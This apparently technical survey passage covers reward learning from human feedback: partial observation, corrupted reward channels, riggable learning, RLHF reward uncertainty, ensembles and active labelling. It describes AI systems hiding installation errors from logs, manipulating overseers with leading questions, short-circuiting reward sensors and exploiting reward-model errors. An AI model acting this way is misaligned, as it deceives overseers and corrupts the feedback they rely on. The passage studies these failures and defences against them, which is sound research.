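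They then asked seven people for five demonstrations and five comparisons on each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. To test each reward function, they fitted β on the other four. Fitting improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but not what it learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose between the two. The study was small and measured reliability without counting people's time. It also relied on giving people a reward function to pursue, which may not be possible for a subtler task.

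### Supervisors who see only part of what happened

An owner can judge perfectly and still mislead the robot if she doesn't see everything it does. Suppose she minds it crossing the flower bed, and it has learned to rake the soil over its tracks. A slow trip by road is worth 0 to her, a quick trip on a clear road is worth 2, and a crossing with raking is worth −11. From the house, she sees only that the parcel came quickly and the bed looks tidy. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot crossed and raked, so she values the delivery at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 11 = 0.7 and prefers it to a slow one.

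If the robot assumes she saw everything, it learns that crossing and raking is worth 0.7, so it goes through the flowers on a day when the road is slow.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem by having the human choose according to the average reward under her beliefs about what happened. For each trajectory, let G be its true total reward and G_obs the total it appears to have. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short. Each is 0 when the difference goes the other way, so

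G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

A robot that learns from her comparisons, and assumes that she sees everything, will maximise G_obs. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **Deceptive inflation.** It looks better than the truly best policy would, and she overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification.** It gives up true reward so that she underestimates it less.

The raked bed is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification can occur if the owner is more suspicious and thinks there is a 20% chance that a quick delivery involved raking. She would then value an honest quick delivery at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 11 = −0.6. The robot can stop at her window to show her its clean wheels, which lowers the true reward from 2 to 1 but convinces her that it used the road. It therefore learns to stop every time.

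Suppose what she sees is fully determined by what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then at least one of these problems arises. This follows from the equation above. The best-looking policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the truly best policy, so its average E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Its average E⁺ must therefore be higher, or its average E⁻ lower, or both.

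In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the user sees. If the user thinks that an empty log probably means the assistant didn't try, hiding a failure looks better than admitting it, and the assistant learns to hide failures. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious user teaches the assistant to produce long logs that she would rather not read. In simulations, the level of suspicion at which the assistant changed its behaviour matched the theory, apart from four cases in the second example.

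### Interpreting what the owner believes

If the robot knew what the owner believed, it could interpret her feedback correctly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and people rated the attempt highly. A learner that knew people believed the hand was holding the ball could apply their high rating to holding the ball.

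This doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In the garden, the robot might know that the owner gives a 10% probability to raking whenever she sees a quick delivery and a tidy bed. Her feedback then reveals only that

0.9 · R(clear road) + 0.1 · R(raked crossing) = 0.7

The true values of 2 and −11 satisfy this equation, but so do 0 and +7. A robot that learned the second pair would choose to rake. Lang and colleagues call the remaining possibilities the ambiguity and show that they can produce arbitrarily high regret.

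A second kind of observation can solve the problem. Suppose the owner is sometimes at the gate and sees the robot arrive by the clear road. Her feedback on those trips shows that R(clear road) = 2, and the first equation then gives R(raked crossing) = (0.7 − 1.8) / 0.1 = −11. The robot can therefore work out what she thinks of a raked crossing even though she has never knowingly watched one.

Lang and Forré give a general condition for when this works. Describe each trajectory by a list of features, λ(ξ), and let its total reward be a weighted sum of them. When the human sees an observation o, she believes in a list of features ε(o), which may be wrong. The robot can recover the reward of every trajectory if, for each one, there are numbers Z such that

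λ(ξ) = Σ_o Z(ξ, o) · ε(o)

In other words, scaling and adding the lists she believes in must be enough to produce the feature list for anything that could happen. If any set of feature weights is possible, this condition is also necessary. In the garden example, the list for a raked crossing is 10 times the list for a quick delivery seen from the house, minus 9 times the list for one seen from the gate. Combining her feedback in the same way gives 10 × 0.7 − 9 × 2 = −11 for the raked crossing.

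Her beliefs can therefore be inaccurate, as long as they vary enough. If every quick delivery left her equally suspicious, the robot could never separate the two values. The multipliers also matter because they can magnify measurement errors. In the garden, an error of 0.1 in measuring her reaction from the house becomes an error of 1 in the reward for raking.

The robot would also have to know her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the reward. The limit on the reward error depends on how clearly the observations separate the possibilities. In four simulated versions of the software example, ordinary learning never found the best policy. A learner that knew the user's exact beliefs found it in three versions but still hid the errors in the fourth. Lang and colleagues attribute one of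 the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

Nobody can write down everything a real person believes about a complicated task. Lang and Forré show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of reward and feedback that the true model allows and meets their condition for recovering the reward. They suggest building such models from large pretrained neural networks, but they haven't tested this. Their main results treat feedback as exact numbers, but for a special case they also work out the ambiguity that remains when the person only chooses between observations.

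The more practical options let the human see more, at least some of the time. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few demanding evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. One rating the owner gives after walking to the flower bed may be more useful than a hundred given from the house. They also suggest letting the human question the system about what it did, though getting truthful answers is an unsolved problem.

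### A corrupted reward channel

Evidence can also be corrupted before it reaches the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a house robot that discovers it can get the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They model this with a corruption function that maps the true reward in each state to the observed reward. The agent is meant to maximize the true reward but sees only the observed one.

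Suppose the owner sends her ratings by radio, and the link behind the shed may be stuck on five stars. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the link is stuck, and that she is equally likely to give it five stars or one for being behind the shed. If she approves, it is certain to receive five stars, and if she disapproves, it receives five only if the link is stuck. A first reading of five stars therefore makes the odds ten to one that she approves.

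The next thousand readings add no evidence, because the link would report five stars each time whether it was relaying her rating or stuck. If the robot wrongly treated every reading as a separate chance of error, it would put the odds at 1,000 to 1 after three readings.

Now suppose she can also rate the strip behind the shed while the robot is at the gate, where the link has a separate 10% chance of being stuck on five stars. If the robot receives five stars there too, the odds that she approves rise to 100 to 1. If it receives one star, she must disapprove, because a stuck link can only show five stars.

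Everitt and colleagues call a state self-observing if the agent can learn that state's reward only by being there. The agent then has no way to check a false reading against reports from other states. Their alternative is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one gives false reports. If both states report that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, the agent can believe them, because they agree and at least one is truthful. If each state reports only its own value, and the reports are again 0 and 1, the true values could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1).

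More generally, suppose that at most q states give false reports. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get a report on that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, the true reports always outnumber the false ones. If two places in the garden may be faulty, the robot needs reports from five. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an agent that can move between all its states learns the true reward in a finite expected time, and its average regret per round falls to zero.

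Without decoupled feedback, Bayesian reasoning isn't enough to guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Even when it can move freely, most states are good and at most two are actually corrupt, its worst-case average regret can be 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt and the highest possible reward is 1. With 100 such states, that is 0.99. An agent with an accurate prior could do much better on average, but no agent can discover from the observed rewards alone that its prior is wrong.

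If the corruption can take any form, changing the prior or the method can't help much. Every set of readings fits some true reward function R and its mirror image, 1 − R, equally well. An agent that does well under one does badly under the other, so its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

Comparing oversight activities by how well they survive such faults gives a different picture from comparing them in bits:

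| Evidence | What the agent can learn about | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rating for the present state | Only where it is now | Nothing can expose a false reading there |
| A human's actions, as in assistance games | How states reachable from here compare | The agent may misread her actions |
| An occasional careful evaluation | Any situation she chooses to evaluate | She may make the same mistake every time |
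| Stories about what people value | Anything a story can describe | The choice of stories may be biased |

Everitt and colleagues consider the last two safest because of the source of their evidence. A rating may carry more information than a story if the rating channel works, but if the channel is faulty, more ratings through it can't reveal the fault.

This advantage depends on the fault being in the place from which the agent observes. If the owner is wrong about which plants are weeds, she will be wrong at the gate, behind the shed and in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues accept that such human errors need different assumptions. As with the six people behind the hedge, more reports help only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

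Another defence is to choose at random among states with high observed reward instead of always seeking the highest. If 30 places in the garden deserve five stars and one more shows five stars because of a fault, a robot that picks one five-star place and stays there may pick the faulty one. If it chooses at random among the 31 each time, it goes to the faulty place about 3% of the time. Everitt and colleagues study a method of this kind, called quantilisation, and conclude that it can help when good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

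### Influencing the answer

A robot that learns its reward while acting on it may be able to produce faulty evidence itself. Suppose it can ask the owner a leading question, to which she answers "shortcut" nine times out of ten whatever she wants. If its update rule still treats her answer as sincere, it expects to gain 0.9 × 1.89 ≈ 1.70 from the leading question, compared with 0.70 from an ordinary one. In fact, it learns nothing from her answer, takes the shortcut nine times out of ten, and averages 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6.

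The robot's probabilities reveal the problem. Before it asks, it thinks there is a 50% chance that she doesn't mind. After the leading question, its posterior averages 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.91, so it can raise its probability that she doesn't mind just by deciding to ask. Genuine learning doesn't allow this. For every policy π, the expected posterior must equal the prior:

Σ_e P(e | π) · P(θ | e, π) = P(θ)

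In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the agent can push its own learning towards a reward that is easier to earn.

They illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the first answer as final. On a small grid, the child gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money if "banker" is the right answer, 1 for reaching a stethoscope if it is "doctor", and −0.1 for every step. If the child asks nobody, it treats the two answers as equally likely.

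Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer to be the correct one. They compared an ordinary learner with one whose reward was defined as whatever the mother would say if asked:

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary learner does | Its own estimate | True reward | Reward of the other learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
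| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable. In the first, the agent knows what its mother will say but wastes four steps getting her to say it, because only a spoken answer changes its reward. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In the second, the agent avoids asking because an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can, if one relabels the reward functions suitably, lead an agent to choose a policy that is certainly worse under every reward function it is considering.

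### When the rule isn't enough

The third case in the table obeys the rule. "Banker" and "doctor" are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the average in either direction. But it can still choose which parent decides, and it chooses the nearer one. The parents disagree half the time, and the child then follows the wrong advice.

Armstrong and colleagues give a more striking example with chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and normally the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if its side loses. The reward function for a white win and the one for a black win each still have a probability of one half, so their average hasn't changed. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

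A stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceability, protects the human's answer. The true reward must depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change, and the agent's learning must consist of finding out those facts. Every process that meets this condition is also unriggable.

The third case in the table fails it. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If asking the mother makes the child certain of "banker", then "banker" must be correct in every world where she would say it, including this one. By the same reasoning, "doctor" must also be correct in this world, because the father would say it. No fixed fact about the right career can satisfy both. In the fourth case the parents never disagree, so the problem doesn't arise.

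A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the reward through what would have happened under some fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that must maximise the reward someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour. The agent can write that reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own reward doesn't help.

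This protection makes the process hard to change later. The designer must define in advance what counts as the owner's answer, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. The condition also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing, since a robot that reliably found out what the owner wanted and did the opposite would satisfy it.

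### Whether fixed human values remove the incentive

One reply is that an agent in an assistance game has no reason to manipulate its evidence, because the human's reward is fixed from the start and the agent gets that reward whatever it believes. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes this reply from the researcher Rohin Shah, who argues that an optimal policy in such a game must respect the rule about expected evidence.

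The leading question shows why he is right about an agent with a correct model. A robot with such a model knows that the owner would say "shortcut" nine times out of ten whether or not she minds. Her answer would therefore leave the robot's probability that she minds at one half, and the robot would take the road. The leading question is worth 0 and the ordinary one 0.70, so the robot asks the ordinary one.

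A Bayesian robot with a wrong model would also expect no gain from biasing her, because the rule always holds within its own beliefs. But it might bias her by accident, with the same effect as deliberate manipulation. If it wrongly believes that the leading question makes her concentrate and raises her β from 0.5 to 1, it values that question at 0.88 and prefers it, but actually averages −3.6.

A robot can have an incentive to ask the leading question deliberately if it predicts people's answers in one way and interprets them in another. For example, a robot might update its reward by a fixed formula but learn by trial and error which questions lead to high scores. It will discover that the leading question works, and the formula will keep treating the answers as sincere. Shah's reply therefore applies to a real system only if the system uses a single, accurate model both to predict people's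 answers and to interpret them.

*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that the problems remain, because someone still has to work out what human preferences are and build that into the agent's assumptions. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the work of Armstrong and colleagues, similarly argues that facts about the world don't by themselves determine facts about preferences, so a designer has to specify how the agent infers preferences from those facts. In the parents example, a Bayesian child would need an opinion about who is right when they disagree. If its prior wrongly favours the father, it will follow him without any manipulation, and the rule won't reveal the error.

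The assumption that values stay fixed may also be false. Suppose the owner minds tracks in the flower bed now, but would stop minding once she had seen those left by a single crossing. That crossing would be worth −10, and each later one would be worth +2 by her new standards. A robot that scored each crossing by her wishes at the time would have a positive total after six more. A robot that kept to her original wishes would never cross, even if she later asked it to. Both robots could act this way while knowing exactly what she wants at every moment.

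*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lets the reward parameter θ change during the process, partly because of what the agent does. The same step can then have different rewards depending on which version of the person judges it. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence in this setting. It also compares eight natural definitions of what an aligned agent should do, and finds that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the agent too cautious to be practical.

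## Reward uncertainty in large neural networks

The robot in the garden can keep a probability for every reward hypothesis because there are only a few. A reward for a language model's answers has to cover any question and any reply, so developers represent it with a neural network that may have billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Nobody can compute an exact posterior over all the networks that would fit the evidence, and most developers keep just one of them.

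### One best estimate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The developer then trains the language model (now the policy) to write answers that score highly. The reward model predicts people's choices with the choice formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the reward. To fit it, the developer searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that several settings of the parameters usually fit the training data about equally well but may score new text differently. The developer doesn't see these differences because they use only one setting.

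A single estimate needn't be a problem. An agent that will get no more evidence, and cares only about expected reward, needs only the mean of its posterior. But the best-fitting network doesn't generally provide that mean, because it doesn't discount the scores it has least evidence for. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and the errors in their scores follow independent bell curves. The posterior mean is then the score divided by 1 plus the variance of its error:

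| Answer | Score | Variance of the error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar style | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

A policy that maximises the score learns the unfamiliar style, although the familiar one is better on average. The problem gets worse as the policy searches through more answers, because the search selects for error as well as for quality. If 100 answers are equally good and the errors in their scores have a variance of 1, the highest score is about 2.5 too high on average.

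Researchers call the result over-optimisation. As training continues, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then falls. Gleave and Irving cite a case in which a language model ended up writing gibberish with high scores. The usual defence is to subtract a penalty from the score of each answer,

κ · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability that the original language model gives it, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the policy close to where it started. But it penalises every departure equally, whether or not the reward model is reliable there.

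### Approximating the posterior

The most common approximation is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting values or training data. The average of their scores is the reward estimate, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several approximations, describes two adjustments that ensembles need. The first is a small penalty on scores far from zero, which prevents members from disagreeing by a constant that has no effect on their predictions. The second is a penalty that keeps each member near its own random starting values, so that the members don't all become alike.

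Fine-tuning a whole network for each ensemble member takes a lot of compute. Some ensembles need less because their members share one network, and only a small "head" is trained for each member to turn the network's internal description of an answer into a score. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise that gives each member a small set of trainable adjustments throughout the network.

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, called an index, and gives a different plausible reward for each index value. In practice it is often an ensemble of heads. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 heads on a model with nine billion parameters. Each head combines a shared estimate with a fixed random network and a trainable one. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

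A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It treats the reward as a weighted sum, w · z(y), of the features z(y) that the network computes for an answer, and approximates the posterior over the weights by a bell curve. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty about an answer is

u(y) = √( z(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ z(y) ), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets how narrow the prior is. Suppose the features are the amounts of clover and flowers a robot crosses, λ = 1, and the owner has compared 100 pairs of routes that differ by one unit of clover and have equal amounts of flowers. The uncertainty is then 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 for a unit of clover and still 1 for a unit of flowers. The calculation needs little compute, but it takes the features as given. If the network assigns the same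 features to a strange answer as to a familiar one, the formula gives both the same uncertainty.

Some networks have a second output that predicts the variance of the reward. This adds almost no computation, but the predicted variance mainly captures noise in people's judgements. If half of all readers like jokes in an answer and half don't, it should stay high however many labels the developer collects. To find where more labels would help, the developer needs the uncertainty due to missing data, called epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes these networks but doesn't test how well their uncertainty estimates predict error.

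### Whether the uncertainty predicts error

The first careful test on language models was discouraging. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and none of their three ways of choosing which comparisons to label did significantly better than choosing at random. At each step, they took 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and revealed the label of one, up to 4,096 labels in total. They tried picking the comparison whose two summaries had the closest predicted scores, the one the ensemble members disagreed about most, and the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

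To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels, so they knew the true probability of each answer. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even a correlation of 0.36 corresponds to only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions came true about 70% of the time. A reward model's predictions can therefore be well calibrated overall even when its uncertainty estimates do little to identify which predictions are wrong.

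Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. They also cautioned that they had tested only one task, and that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than those in the pool.

The more recent *RewardUQ* compares ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, a Bayesian last layer and dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its features. All four had small calibration errors, less than 0.1 on average for the predicted preference probabilities and less than 0.01 for the upper and lower limits on those probabilities. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because limits of 0 and 1 would have no error by this measure. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks the methods by how often they are confident and right, with a deduction for being confident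 and wrong.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice between these methods. Both methods did much better on a network that had already been trained as a reward model than on a general language model. Adapters and dropout depended less on the starting network, but their computing needs limited the tests to models of up to four billion parameters. *RewardUQ* didn't train policies on these reward models, so its ranking may not match how well the methods prevent over-optimisation.

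### Ensembles against over-optimisation

An ensemble doesn't have to predict every error to be useful. It can help if its members disagree about the answers that a policy would otherwise exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining the scores of five reward models. Suppose the five score two answers like this:

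| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1, 1.1, 0.9, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Unfamiliar | 3, 2.5, 0, 2, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

The mean favours the unfamiliar answer, and the two cautious rules favour the familiar one.

Coste and colleagues needed to know the true reward to measure over-optimisation. They followed an earlier study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the data for much smaller reward models, then scores the policies trained against those smaller models. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

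In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble picked the best. With clean labels, this improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by about 75%. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation with either kind of label, but using the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small penalty, κ = 0.01, to prevent it. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced performance.

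Combining scores cautiously can't correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble makes. If all five had given the unfamiliar answer a 3, every rule in the table would have chosen it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found cases in which a policy exploited such errors. Ensembles generalised better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but separate pretraining didn't eliminate the problem.

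Separate pretraining also takes more computing than any other way of diversifying an ensemble, and much of the later work avoids it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one reward model with three linear heads and reports less over-optimisation than with a single head. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters prevented reward hacking better than linear heads did. A developer who chooses heads to save computing should therefore check for errors the heads share, because those errors won't show up in the ensemble's own uncertainty.

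### Choosing which answers to label

Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active labelling could save much of this time, and later experiments have been far more favourable to it than theirs were.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had a small language model write 100 candidate answers to each prompt and then chose two of them for comparison. They estimated uncertainty about the reward with an ensemble of ten heads. The most successful rule for choosing the pair was double Thompson sampling, which picks a head at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws heads again until one gives a different answer the highest score. This rule needed about a tenth as many comparisons as random pairs, which took 30,000 to reach the same performance.

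Another rule, infomax, picked the pair whose outcome the heads disagreed about most. It did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept gathering information about answers that already seemed likely to be poor. Lindner and colleagues had found the same fault in robots that tried to learn the whole reward function.

Asghari and colleagues went further by training the policy as the labels arrived. For each prompt, their nine-billion-parameter model writes 16 answers, and the method selects for labeling the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the 100 heads. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A person comparing the lowest-variance pair could reveal at most a preference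 about wording.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The baseline collected all its labels on the original model's answers before training began, so the method needed fewer labels partly because it updated the policy while collecting them. Updating with randomly chosen pairs already did much better than the baseline, and choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further.

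Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving in labels, with one million as effective as a billion. That figure comes from extending fitted curves, and a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the baseline received in the experiment. The labels in this study and the 2024 one came from large reward models fitted to human data. These simulators follow the choice formula exactly, and the learning methods assume the same formula, so the savings could be smaller with real people.

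Asghari and colleagues use what is essentially infomax, which had performed relatively poorly in the 2024 study. One likely reason for the difference is that their candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so information about its current answers is mostly information about good answers. In the 2024 study, the candidates came from an unchanged model.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested a wider range of rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a rule picked two, and a large language model judged which was better. They used each dataset to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The gains over the starting model were:

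| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely best answer, one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues, who developed the last two rules, treat differences below 0.008 in the middle column and 0.02 in the last as noise. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of their rules gave better results than fine-tuning on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the older rules. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active choice.

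These results are hard to explain by information gain alone. If one answer is clearly better than the other, the judge's verdict is predictable, so a Bayesian learner learns little from it. But DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap in quality gives it a clearer signal. When they replaced DPO with two related training methods, random pairs did much better than before, although only with large datasets. How useful a label is therefore depends on the training method as well as on how much information the label gives about the reward.

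The savings are in labels only, because all 30 models still had to answer every prompt. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on the number of labels needed, which depends on the problem.

### Human labels, AI labels and tests

Dwaracherla, Asghari, Melikidze and their colleagues decide in advance what kind of label to use and choose only which answers to label. A developer with a budget also has to choose whether a label comes from a person, an AI judge or, for some tasks, an automatic test.

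AI labels can cost far less than human labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that an AI can label nine answers to one prompt for about ¥0.35, while having three people compare every pair of those answers costs about ¥150. (At the paper's own price of ¥6.3 per pair, the human comparisons would cost ¥227.) Even at the lower figure, human labels cost more than 400 times as much. If an AI label were right only 53% of the time, it would provide 0.0026 bits of information, so 400 such labels on separate questions would provide slightly more than one faultless human label.

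That calculation implies that developers should never pay for human labels only if the AI's errors are independent. A judge biased towards long answers has that bias on every prompt, so more of its labels make the reward model learn the bias more precisely. As with quick and careful review, the relevant measure is the information a human label adds to the AI labels the developer already has, I(θ; human label | AI labels), divided by its price.

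*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares other methods with one that needs no judge. This method pairs an answer from a language model with 32 billion parameters with one from a related model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. Fine-tuning on these pairs with DPO gave the highest gain of any method, 0.137. But a reward model trained on them gained only 0.100, the lowest of any method and far less than one trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a judge.

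Uncertainty could also determine when to get a better label. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) states this idea in its title. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies active labelling to tasks with checkable answers, choosing during training which ones to get labels for. As future work on written critiques, Asghari and colleagues suggest that a person could check an AI's explanation of why one answer is better, instead of comparing two long answers unaided. Comparing these options directly would require measuring how much each reduces the same reward model's error per unit of cost.

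### An explicit belief about the user's goal

Ensembles represent uncertainty about what people in general prefer. An assistant may also be uncertain about what its current user wants, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF gives it little incentive to reduce that uncertainty. If annotators judge one reply at a time, a confident guess may score higher than a clarifying question. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero, an assistant that helps build houses in Minecraft, instead explicitly represents its uncertainty about the user's goal.

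The building area has 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of ten kinds of block, including air. After every move, a neural network predicts how likely each kind is at each position. These predictions take 11,000 numbers, far fewer than the number of possible houses. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so if the assistant is 70% sure that a position should be stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The total reward is the sum of the rewards at each position, so the assistant can calculate the expected reward without a probability for each complete house.

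The network also predicts the user's next action. A search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick a good one. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that had to learn the goal and the right actions together. Most of the blocks it placed early on were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with adjustments, it built at most 7% of the house, compared with about 27% for AssistanceZero.

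The quality of the belief is limited by the quality of the simulated user that the assistant trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users and found that those that only maximised reward predicted real players badly and built much too fast. They chose one that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Working alone, this simulated user needed 245 block placements and removals. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced this only to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179.

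Real players then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others like them, which is what an assistant should do if it treats a correction as evidence about the whole design.

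Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with full RLHF, because an annotator can't easily say whether a single step to the left is better than a step up. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of an explicit belief over imitation, but not over a learned reward model. They propose extending the method to chat, where the moves would be messages and the hidden goal would be a written description of the task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, but its judge would again be a neural network whose errors it could learn to exploit.
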